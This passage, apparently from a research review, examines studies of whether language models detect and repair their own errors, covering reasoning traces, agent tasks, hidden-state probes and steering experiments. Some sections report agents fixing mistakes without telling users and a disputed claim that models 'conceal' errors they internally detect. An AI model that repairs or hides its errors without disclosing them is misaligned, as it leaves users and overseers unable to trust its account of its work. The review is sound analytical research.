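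Models left some answers uncorrected even after noticing a problem. In a third to two-thirds of the traces where a model pointed out a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no effective revision. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them, as Doubao 2.1 Pro did with 653 of the 1,084 it found. These failures resemble that of the speaker in Schegloff and colleagues' transcripts who noticed the trouble but never managed to fix the sentence.

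The comparison between models is less reliable. The recorded reasoning averaged 154 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.5 and more than 19,000 for Kimi K3, so the visible text probably leaves out most of what some models did. The study also doesn't separate silent corrections from announced ones. It identifies an "aha" from a change in the reasoning and the evidence behind it, and a model can make such a change without saying it made a mistake.

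Human readers have rated reflections somewhat more favorably. In He, Li and colleagues' study of early reasoning models, annotators judged about 68% of reflections useless. But the researchers had chosen solutions that were likely to contain errors, so these reflections had more to correct than those in *First Try Matters*.

### Does changing course help?

Reasoning models sometimes switch approaches partway through a problem, with a phrase such as "wait, let's re-evaluate". Developers and researchers have called these switches "aha moments" and treated them as signs of insight. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this view on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o labelled more than a million traces and found a change of approach in 6.31% of them. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the answer was right in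 2.57% of traces with a change and 16.44% of those without.

That comparison makes changing course look worse than it is, because the model changed course most often on the sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved either way. On maths alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points.

Even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing course does harm. A model has more reason to reconsider when an attempt is going badly, so the attempts in which it does so would tend to be worse anyway. The result is good evidence that an announced change of course doesn't usually rescue the answer. (The paper also gives two incompatible rates for DeepSeek-R1 on maths, 4.96% in one table and at most 0.25% in another, so its results for that model are hard to use.)

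d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then made the model reconsider by adding a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". On maths, accuracy rose from 32% to 41%. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the cue does more than flip answers at random.

This improvement is less impressive given how often the first attempt was wrong. Of 320,000 first attempts, about 217,000 were wrong and 103,000 were right. The second attempt fixed 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled 23% of the right ones, so accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was already right more than half the time would have become less accurate. Fixing a wrong answer is harder than spoiling a right one, so the cue may still have prompted useful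 work, but it didn't help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The study also can't measure silent changes of approach, as the researchers acknowledge. Its detector first looks for an explicit cue such as "wait" or "actually", and records no change if it finds none.

### Checks that have no effect

A check can also be correct and still have no influence on the answer. Zhao and colleagues measure this influence by slightly altering the numbers in one step and asking the model for its final answer straight away. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps as the model wrote them and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too. The step's score is

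score = ½ (|change in confidence, earlier steps intact| + |change in confidence, earlier steps altered|)

where "confidence" is the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning. Suppose that altering a step lowers this from 0.900 to 0.896 in the first case and from 0.300 to 0.298 in the second. The score is then 0.003, and since this is below their threshold of 0.005, they call the step decorative.

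By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of the model's own work. The score does pick out steps that matter less, since Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had it answer from the rest.

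The first half of the score is less informative about checks, because if the earlier steps already lead to the right answer, a check that confirms it should make little difference. In the second half, the earlier steps contain wrong numbers, so a correct check could fix the answer. The earlier example of a model ignoring a correct check is of this second kind. The total share of decorative steps doesn't show how often models ignore correct checks, since it includes steps of every kind.

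### Correction as a figure of speech

Outside reasoning traces, text can have the form of a correction without correcting a mistake. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical rhetorical term for going back over one's words to strengthen or change them. Nobody had claimed that it was a course, so the example has no reparandum.

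Boggia counted a family of such phrases in human texts and in the output of three Claude models. The models used them about twice as often as people did in speeches (33.5 versus 14.9 per 10,000 words), but far less often in informal answers to questions (1.3 versus 8.2). The samples were small, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for tests on seven kinds of text. In a separate test on Italian, only 17% of the phrases that the detector flagged in human text were real examples of the figure of speech. A search for corrective wording therefore needs a second step that checks whether anything was corrected.

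### Mistakes in agents' work

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, can make mistakes that change more than text. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) took 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, restored the situation just after each one, and had twelve models continue from there. In one case, an agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the action had succeeded.

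Without help, agents corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 runs, or about 2%. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, reached 21% on the tasks it attempted. Most runs continued from another model's mistake, so these figures aren't quite rates of self-repair. They also include 15 errors that were impossible to fix and 57 for which the researchers couldn't establish a fix. Completing the task didn't mean an agent had repaired the damage. On one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained.

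The study also records whether the agent told the user about the error. In a follow-up on telecom tasks, the published counts imply that in about 14 of the 257 runs where the agent corrected the error (roughly 5%), it never told the user. This isn't a natural rate of silent repair, because in all but 27 of the 257 runs the researchers had told the agent that there was an error, shown it where the error was or given it a repair plan. The plans also reminded agents to get the user's consent where needed.

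Drift is harder to study this way because it has no single wrong action to start from. None of these studies measures how often a model drifts from its task unprovoked and then returns without comment. To measure this, researchers would have to score each turn of a long conversation or task against the original instructions and find places where the score fell, then recovered without a reminder from the user. They could then check whether the model mentioned the lapse.

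The agent recordings could provide a narrower count sooner. Dokme and colleagues started from 4,568 complete runs, and the histories they kept can include earlier errors that the agent undid by itself. Counting those errors and checking whether the agent reported them would give a natural rate of silent repair for actions.

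## Probes: what hidden states reveal about errors the text does not mention

A model may compute information about an error without writing it down, and counting corrections in the text will miss this. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden state and predict one property from it, such as whether the answer is wrong.

### How researchers train and score a probe

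Yuan and colleagues used a simple and common design. They had a model solve 100 maths problems step by step and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each solution. They labelled the solution 1 if its answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, then fitted a logistic regression:

p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses σ to convert the total into a probability. Training picks the weights that make the known labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. Researchers call this a linear probe because it only takes a weighted sum, so it can do little computation of its own.

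A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. A probe with that many weights can fit almost any set of 100 labels, including random ones, so its score has to come from solutions it did not see in training.

The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

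The AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can make a probe look more useful than it is in practice. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95, and its scores for right and wrong solutions form two bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that flags 5% of right solutions then catches about 75% of wrong ones. If 10 solutions in 1,000 are wrong, the probe flags seven or eight of them, along with about 50 right ones.

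A high AUROC does not show whether the probe detects the error itself or something that tends to accompany errors, such as a hard question.

### How well probes predict wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues tested nine models. The cross-validated scores come from training on four fifths of the 100 problems and testing on the rest, in rotation. The held-out scores come from 200 other problems.

| Model | Problems solved | Cross-validated AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
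| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | not given |

The researchers' headline score of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B. The other four models with a held-out test scored between 0.72 and 0.85, still well above chance. The cross-validated scores are less reliable because the researchers used them to choose each model's best layer, and the 1.5B model's score fell by almost 0.2 on new problems.

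The highest score, 0.977, may come from the probe detecting unfinished solutions. The 72B model solved fewer problems than the 1.5B model, which is very strange given its size. The researchers list a limit of 512 tokens for step-by-step solutions, so many of the 72B model's solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. A probe that reads the last token could easily tell a finished solution from one that was cut off. The researchers don't report how many solutions hit the limit, so it is unclear how much this affected any of the scores.

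Yuan and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 after each answer. The ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, they predicted errors better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.674. Generating five solutions and checking whether they agreed reached 0.823, and the probe scored higher still. For this model at least, the hidden state holds a good deal of information about errors that isn't reflected in the stated confidence.

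### Do models conceal their errors?

Yuan and colleagues go further and argue that models conceal what they know. Their main evidence comes from the first step of each solution, where a probe on the hidden state predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier that read the text of the same step scored 0.590. They call the difference of 0.197 the concealment gap.

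The gap is much less certain than it looks. The first-step score comes from only 89 solutions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840. The lower end is 0.04 above the text classifier's score, which is itself uncertain. The table with the text result gives a sample of 200, so the two scores may not come from the same solutions. The researchers also write that the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance, but the full-trace score in that comparison is 0.800, measured on those 89 solutions, not 0.95.

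The text classifier was also a weak baseline. It weights words by how often they appear and how rare they are elsewhere, so it can't check a calculation. In one printed example, the model has to work out how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 litres a day each. It correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 and rates its confidence at 5 out of 5. Yuan and colleagues present this as an error with no surface cues, but anyone who reads the question can see it in the model's working, even though the model doesn't acknowledge it.

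The two classifiers also had different information because the hidden state reflects both the question and the first step, while the text classifier read only the step.

A stronger text classifier nearly closes the gap. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) collected 144,000 reasoning traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their text classifier used eleven features, including the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while a probe on the hidden states scored 0.81 for both. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance. This comparison used whole traces, so it doesn't refute the first-step result,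 but it shows how much such a gap depends on the text classifier.

The word "conceal" is also a problem because it implies that the model could have reported the error and held back, which the gap doesn't show. A model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so a reader with the same text and the same model could compute them too. The gap measures how much harder it is to extract the information from the words than from the hidden states.

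### Errors or hard problems?

A signal at the first step usually comes before the model has made any error. At that point the probe can only be predicting failure, and it could do so from the question's difficulty alone. Subhnil and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe, applied before the model had written anything, separated competition problems the model would fail from those it would solve.

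To test this explanation, Yuan and colleagues had models solve each of 50 problems five times, with some randomness, and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so difficulty was identical. The table shows the number of problems with both kinds of solution, the probe's average score for each kind, and the effect size d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores. The last column converts d to an approximate AUROC, Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, assuming that the scores for each kind follow bell curves of equal width.

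| Model | Mixed problems | Right | Wrong | d | Approximate AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | not given | not given | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper's text does not match these figures. It reports effects from 0.55 to 0.83 and describes the differences as significant, but no effect in the table is as large as 0.83, and the 14B model's 0.13 is far below the range. With about 90 solutions, an effect of 0.13 could easily be chance. The reasoning model's difference is in the opposite direction, and it isn't significant either.

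Even the larger effects are modest. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC falls from about 0.95 across different problems to roughly 0.65 within the same problem, so much of the headline result probably comes from differences between problems. The results still suggest that the hidden states of some models carry information about a particular attempt, but the samples are too small to estimate how much.

A probe trained on maths also did little better than chance on multiple-choice science questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55. If models had a general signal that an answer is wrong, the probe should have transferred better.

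### Finding the step that went wrong

To correct an error without starting again, a model needs some information about where the error is. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could locate the error.

They first had to define it. They cut each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and let the model continue from many of these points, usually eight or sixteen times each. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates V_t, the chance of success after step t. The best chance still available in the trace is then

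V*_t = max of V_t′ over all steps t′ ≥ t

and the failing step is the first one at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. Some wrong traces have no such step because the model could still have recovered at the end. Others were hopeless from the start because the problem was too hard.

A probe trained to find the failing step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of 2,289 test cases. A rule that always picked a point at the same fraction of the trace's length, without using the hidden states, came that close in 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings.

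The hidden states may still contain the error's location. The researchers read some of the states at the wrong position, and they think a bigger problem is that a few continuations per step give only a noisy estimate of where a trace failed. But these probes are not yet evidence that a model has located its own error.

The probe that predicted wrong answers also missed some kinds of failure more than others. For the 8B model, it rated the answer as more likely right than wrong in 81% of the traces that a single step had ruined, but in only 47% of those from which the model could still have recovered. The probe may be detecting uncertainty, since a model that could still recover may be less certain than one that has settled on a wrong path. But a second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, showed the opposite pattern. The difference between the two kinds of failure therefore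 depends as much on how the researchers trained the probe as on the model.

### Predicting which errors a model can correct

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, come closer to studying repair. They asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions and told it to answer without reasoning. They then showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second.

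The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the newline straight after the answer, before the model was asked to check it. When the first answer was wrong, the probe predicted whether the model would reject it with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities. The basis for the model's verdict is therefore largely present in the hidden state before the request to check.

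Predicting whether the correction would succeed was much harder. The model changed a wrong answer in 856 cases, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance, at 0.475. But simple features of the question and answer text, such as its words and length, reached 0.585. The probe's advantage over these features is small, so the evidence from Gemma's trivia answers only weakly supports the claim that this signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix an error.

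Results elsewhere were stronger, with an AUROC of 0.774 for Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia and 0.862 for Gemma on labelling how two sentences relate. Success is easier to predict on the labelling task because it has only three labels, so a model that drops a wrong one has two left to choose from. The researchers also controlled for difficulty better than most probe studies do. They measured how often Gemma got each trivia question right in 20 separate attempts, and the probe still added information once they had taken this into account.

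Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the signal. When they scrambled the answer in the checking prompt, the model could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the newline alone, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring it at the next token had no effect, although a probe could read the model's verdict there just as well. A probe can therefore succeed at a position where the hidden state doesn't influence what the model does.

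Removing the newline's information from an otherwise intact prompt had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same signal. The newline state is enough to support error detection but isn't necessary for it.

This is good evidence of detection, but the corrections came only after two prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether the same signal leads a model to correct itself when nobody asks.

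### Detecting an error is easier than correcting it

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared the two abilities directly by training models from scratch on maths problems. A program generates the problems, so the researchers can check every step. Each solution defines one quantity after another, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on.

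The first experiments used models trained only on correct solutions. Right after a model named the next quantity, a nearly linear probe predicted whether that quantity was ready to compute, with 99% accuracy over all possible quantities. When the model had just made its first mistake, however, the probe detected it only about 60% of the time. Most quantities are easy cases that the model would get right anyway. Its mistakes occur where its internal information is poorest, so accuracy on ordinary cases overstates how well a probe detects real errors.

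The same caution applies to *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and Hong, 2025). Some of its probes judged individual reasoning steps with up to 85% accuracy, but GPT-4o wrote the incorrect steps in the school maths data, so a probe could do well on that data partly by recognising another model's writing.

Ye and colleagues then deleted each step the probe flagged and had the model try again, up to ten times. This raised accuracy only from 78% to 80% on one of the hardest sets of problems. With a perfect error detector and 50 retries, accuracy reached about 87%. Many problems still went unsolved because trying again at random doesn't always produce the right step.

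Training on corrections worked much better. The researchers inserted wrong steps into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. Models trained on this data from the start reached 95% accuracy on the same problems, and they rarely needed to go back unless the training data contained a great many mistakes. Retraining only a small part of a finished model on similar data brought no significant improvement, although a comparably small adjustment had been enough to build the error detector.

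In this setting, a model can have a usable error signal and still be unable to act on it. The problems are artificial and the models were trained on nothing else, so the percentages won't apply to commercial systems. The repairs these models learned are also overt, since the marker shows each one.

### Telling repaired runs from ordinary ones

Phan and colleagues studied runs that contained a repair, whereas the other probes in this section were trained mostly on errors that models had left in place. For each of 1,000 school maths questions, they paired an ordinary run with a recovered run. In the ordinary run, the trace and the final answer were both right. In the recovered run, the trace contained a planted error and reached a wrong conclusion, but the final answer was right. They averaged each run's hidden states over all the tokens of the final answer and trained a linear probe to distinguish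 the two kinds of run.

The separation was nearly perfect. On new problems from the same set, the AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for all four models, and at least 0.996 on competition problems.

Every recovered run, but no ordinary run, has a false sum in its trace, and the hidden states of the answer draw on the trace. A probe could therefore reach 1.000 by detecting the planted text, without detecting the repair. On the school maths problems, the separation also appears almost from the first layers, which is early for a signal that the model has detected an error.

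Phan and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two checks. First, they applied the finished probe to runs in which a planted error led to a wrong answer. A probe that detected only the planted text should class nearly all of these runs as recovered, while one that detected only recovery should class almost none that way. The standard version classed 64% to 68% of them as recovered, compared with about 99% or more of the real recoveries. The researchers treat 64% to 68% as close to the 50% expected from random guessing and conclude that the probe captures hidden critique. But a probe that misclassifies about two thirds of failures as recoveries is probably responding in large part to the planted text.

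The second check is more convincing because it compares recovered runs with unrecovered ones. All of these runs contain a planted error, so the planted text can't explain the result. A new probe trained to separate the two groups had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on school maths and 0.86 to 0.96 on competition problems.

The content of the final answer could still explain the probe's result. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens, and by then the model has written 3 + 4 = 7 in a recovered run, whereas in an unrecovered one it may have repeated the 6. The probe may therefore only be detecting whether the answer is right. The problems on which the model recovers are probably also easier, so the confound from the work of Yuan and colleagues applies here too.

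### From an error signal to a repair

Most of these probes can't find covert repairs because of how researchers label the data. Yuan and colleagues and Subhnil and colleagues count a solution as an error only if its final answer is wrong. A silently repaired solution therefore gets the same label as one with no mistake, and training pushes the probe to treat the two alike.

A better test could use the egg problem and others like it. For each problem, researchers would plant an error in the trace, sample the model's final answer many times from that same trace, and keep the problem if the model sometimes corrected the error and sometimes repeated it. At the last token before the answer, all runs of a problem have the same text and therefore the same hidden states, so a probe there could predict only how often the model corrects the error. To predict the outcome of a single run, the probe would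 have to read the hidden states after the runs diverge but before the model writes the disputed sum. Comparing the probe with a strong text classifier given the same words would show how much the hidden states add.

Even a successful prediction would show only that a signal came before the repair. To show that the signal caused the repair, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the repair changes too. Yuan and colleagues tried this and found little or no improvement in the answers.

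## Interventions: what happens when a model's internal states are changed

Researchers can test whether a model uses an error signal by changing its hidden states while it generates text.

One method is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states at one layer, usually at every new token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes h in the opposite direction. In the other method, ablation, researchers might remove a direction by subtracting its contribution from the hidden state, or remove a whole component by replacing its output with zeros or with its output on unrelated text.

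If adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model correct more errors and subtracting it makes the model correct fewer, the direction can influence correction, but the model may not rely on it in ordinary use. A drop in correction after ablation is also ambiguous, because removing almost any part of a network may do some harm. Researchers therefore need to make a similar change elsewhere in the network and check that it doesn't have the same effect.

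### Pushing a model off topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used steering to cause errors. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. Most of their steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject.

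In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering its internal states towards "body positions". The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray mention of Snell's law, which belongs to optics. The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance, meaning that the model recovers by itself while the steering is still on.

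When researchers cause drift by steering a model, they know its cause. This drift differs somewhat from drift in a long conversation because steering acts from the first token, so an answer can be off topic from the start. Steering that began halfway through a good answer would resemble conversational drift more closely.

Changing a feature weakly has hardly any effect, and changing it very strongly produces gibberish, so the researchers searched for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100 for each feature. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each response into attempts and scored them, counting a new attempt only where the text openly started over.

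Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% its last attempt scored higher than its first. The other four models, a smaller Llama and three versions of Gemma 2, were each below 1%. This comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training. The researchers chose the layer at which they steered the 70B model partly because recoveries were clearer there. That layer is 41% of the way through the network, compared with 48% to 62% in the other models, which leaves more of the network to counteract the steering.

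None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart, so the steering did cause the restarts. But unsteered answers averaged about 91 points, which left the models almost nothing to correct. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the models react to the steering itself or to the bad text it produces.

The recoveries don't depend on the autoencoder. When the researchers steered the 70B model with directions taken from its hidden states on random Wikipedia article titles, it restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 responses.

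However, a restart counts as "improved" even if the last attempt scores only one point higher than the first. About half of the 70B model's restarts met this standard, which is roughly what chance would produce if both attempts were equally good on average. With weaker steering, the share rose as high as 83%, but each strength had at most about half a dozen restarts.

An instruction had a much larger effect than any change in steering strength. When the researchers told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a restart that improved the answer rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer, with or without the instruction.

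Training gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of an answer that strays to another subject, followed by an admission of the mistake and a fresh start. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The models that learned to write "Ah! I made a mistake" also improved less at correcting errors than at announcing corrections.

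### Reacting to the text or resisting the push

By the time the model restarts, the intervention has changed its hidden states and its context contains off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues ran two controls to separate the effects of the changed states from those of the text.

In one experiment, researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered responses, put them at the start of a new reply, and let the model continue without steering. The model explicitly restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under continuous steering on the same questions, it restarted in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

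Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. The gap between the two restart rates is less informative, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages, so they excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. The difference in success is easier to interpret, because the steered model is still being steered when it writes its second attempt.

The other control looked at how the model stays on topic after restarting. The researchers took 447 successful recoveries and compared three kinds of steered text, scored for relevance:

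| Text under steering | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| A new answer with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| A continuation of on-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| What the model wrote after correcting itself | 54.5 |

Text after a real correction scored 45.8 points above the baseline. On-topic text in the context helps the model stay on topic, which accounts for 21.8 points of that improvement. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery and that something else must explain the rest, perhaps the wording of the correction or some internal process.

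Selection could explain part of the remainder. The 447 recoveries are, by definition, cases in which the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the researchers in effect picked the text in the bottom row for its quality. They did not pick the new continuations in the same way. A fairer comparison would include restarts that failed, or would generate several new continuations from the point just after each correction.

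In perceptual loop theory, speakers monitor their speech through an outer loop, by hearing it, and through an inner loop, by checking the speech plan. The model's restarts resemble outer-loop repairs, since it can produce them from finished text with no disturbance in its hidden states. Its resistance to the push resembles the inner loop less closely. Levelt's inner loop detects an error and starts a repair, but a model might stay on topic without detecting anything, simply because the recent text influences the next word more than the push does.

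To look for an inner loop, researchers would have to keep the push and remove the off-topic text, much as loud noise in headphones leaves speakers with only their speech plan to monitor. The second row of the table comes close, because the model had clean text in its context and a push in its hidden states. If it had stopped to write that something was wrong, it would have been reacting to the push. But the researchers report only how relevant its continuations were, not whether any contained such a remark.

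### Switching off 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to the restarts. They paired each question with either its own answer or an answer to a different question, and selected 26 features whose activity differed between the two cases. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the 70B model's restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% of steered responses, a fall of 25%, and reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before (27.4 points compared with 26.3), so the ablation had not simply damaged the model's answers.

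Ablating random features that were active about as often and as strongly was the right control for this experiment, and it did not reduce restarts. The check on new questions is much weaker. The researchers report that ablation cut successful recoveries by 30–45% on 20 new questions, but their table shows a drop of only 24%, from 5.0% to 3.8%, for ablating all 26 features. With about 240 responses in each condition, that is a drop from about 12 recoveries to nine.

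It is also unclear what these features do. Eighteen were more active in off-topic text and eight in on-topic text, yet switching off either group alone reduced restarts on the new questions. Some of their automatic labels, such as "Hesitation and uncertainty markers" and "Expressions of dismay", seem relevant, but others concern document formatting. If some of the features help the model write words like "wait", switching them off would lower the count of restarts even if the model still recovered just as often without saying so. The experiment therefore shows that the features affect reporting, but does not establish that they affect detection or correction.

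In 146 recoveries, the features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in responses that had stayed on topic. This timing doesn't show that the activity is specific to recovery, because the features could be responding to off-topic text in general. A more useful comparison would be with responses that went off topic and never recovered.

### Recoveries that nobody counted

All these figures exclude silent recovery. A response that began with body positions and moved to probability without comment would count as a single attempt. In the control without steering, the model did not explicitly restart in at least 86% of cases, but in some of those it may have returned to the question without saying so.

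The researchers searched for a steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points, and this hides another form of resistance. If a model's later layers cancelled half of the steering before it affected the text, the search would settle on a strength about twice as high. Two models could therefore differ greatly in this internal resistance and still look the same in the results.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried to measure silent recovery in the text, but later dropped the measure. A judge rated each response from 0 to 10 for a shift back towards the question, and a person then rated 40 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores. The responses that the judge had rated 8 or higher averaged only 3.3 from the person. The judge had given high marks to answers that never left the topic, answers in other languages, and answers with mild but constant traces of the steered topic.

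A better measure could avoid most of these mistakes. Researchers could start with the pasted-in text control, because they already know that its opening is off topic. A judge would see one passage of the continuation at a time, in random order, and rate separately how well it answers the question and how much it concerns the steered topic. A response would count as a silent recovery only if several off-topic passages were followed by several on-topic ones, with no acknowledgement in between. Researchers could also count equally large shifts from on topic to off topic in steered responses, to estimate how many apparent recoveries are ordinary variation.

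This measure would also show what the 26 features do. If switching them off reduced spoken restarts and increased silent recoveries by about the same amount, their main role would be reporting.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues used steering on silent repair itself. They built their direction from the 1,000 pairs of ordinary and recovered runs on which they had trained their first probe, where only the recovered runs contain a planted error. For each pair, they subtracted the ordinary run's average hidden state over the final answer from the recovered run's, then averaged the differences:

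v = (1/N) · Σ (h_recovered − h_ordinary)

They call v the critique vector. Features that don't differ consistently between the two kinds of run, such as the subject of a problem, tend to cancel out, leaving whatever recovered runs share and ordinary runs lack. That includes the planted error as well as any process that corrects it.

To interpret the vector, the researchers compared it with the directions that the model uses to choose words. For R1-32B, the closest matches included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". For Qwen3-4B, they included "wrongly" and "Nope". These matches are suggestive because the final answers that the researchers print from recovered runs contain no such words. But the matches come from layer 57 in R1-32B and layer 29 in Qwen3-4B, while the researchers steered at layers 44 and 21.

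They chose those layers by trying each one on training problems and keeping the layer where adding and subtracting the vector made the most difference. On test problems with a planted error, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer in 77% of cases without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added and just over 50% with it subtracted. The other models and problem sets showed the same pattern.

These percentages are based on correct final answers, so they combine silent repairs with corrections inside the trace. Since the vector points towards words like "Wait", adding it might mainly lead the model to correct the error openly. The paper doesn't report how many of the extra recoveries were silent and how many were open.

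The vector also affected how well models found errors in other people's solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, adding the vector raised each model's accuracy by about two points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points. As a control, the researchers steered with the model's internal representation of the word "wrong", which had small and inconsistent effects. A random vector of the same length as the critique vector would have been a better control, because the vector for a word may be much shorter and so have a weaker effect.

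A second version of the vector was built from competition problems. Subtracting it lowered R1-32B's accuracy on harder ProcessBench problems by 20 points, while adding it raised accuracy by at most five, which suggests that a model's checking is easier to disrupt than to improve.

On benchmarks without planted errors, the gains were small. Adding the vector raised R1-14B's score on MATH500 from 94.2% to 95.6% but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 93.0% to 92.8%. Several gains on AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, are only one more correct answer. The largest gain on school maths was Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same model had solved about 96% of those problems in the researchers' earlier runs. Something else in the setup must have changed, which makes that gain hard to interpret.

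### Four interventions that failed

By contrast, Yuan and colleagues concluded that a probe's signal could be used to detect wrong answers but not to correct them. They tried four ways of using the signal to improve the answers, and describe it as "diagnostic, not causal".

Their steering used the probe's own weights as the direction. With ŵ as those weights scaled to length 1, they changed each hidden state to

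h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

The product h · ŵ measures how far the hidden state points in the error direction. Qwen2.5-3B solved 53% of problems without steering and at most 56% with it. Its accuracy fell to 47% at the strongest setting. The 7B model solved 60% without steering and at most 64% with it.

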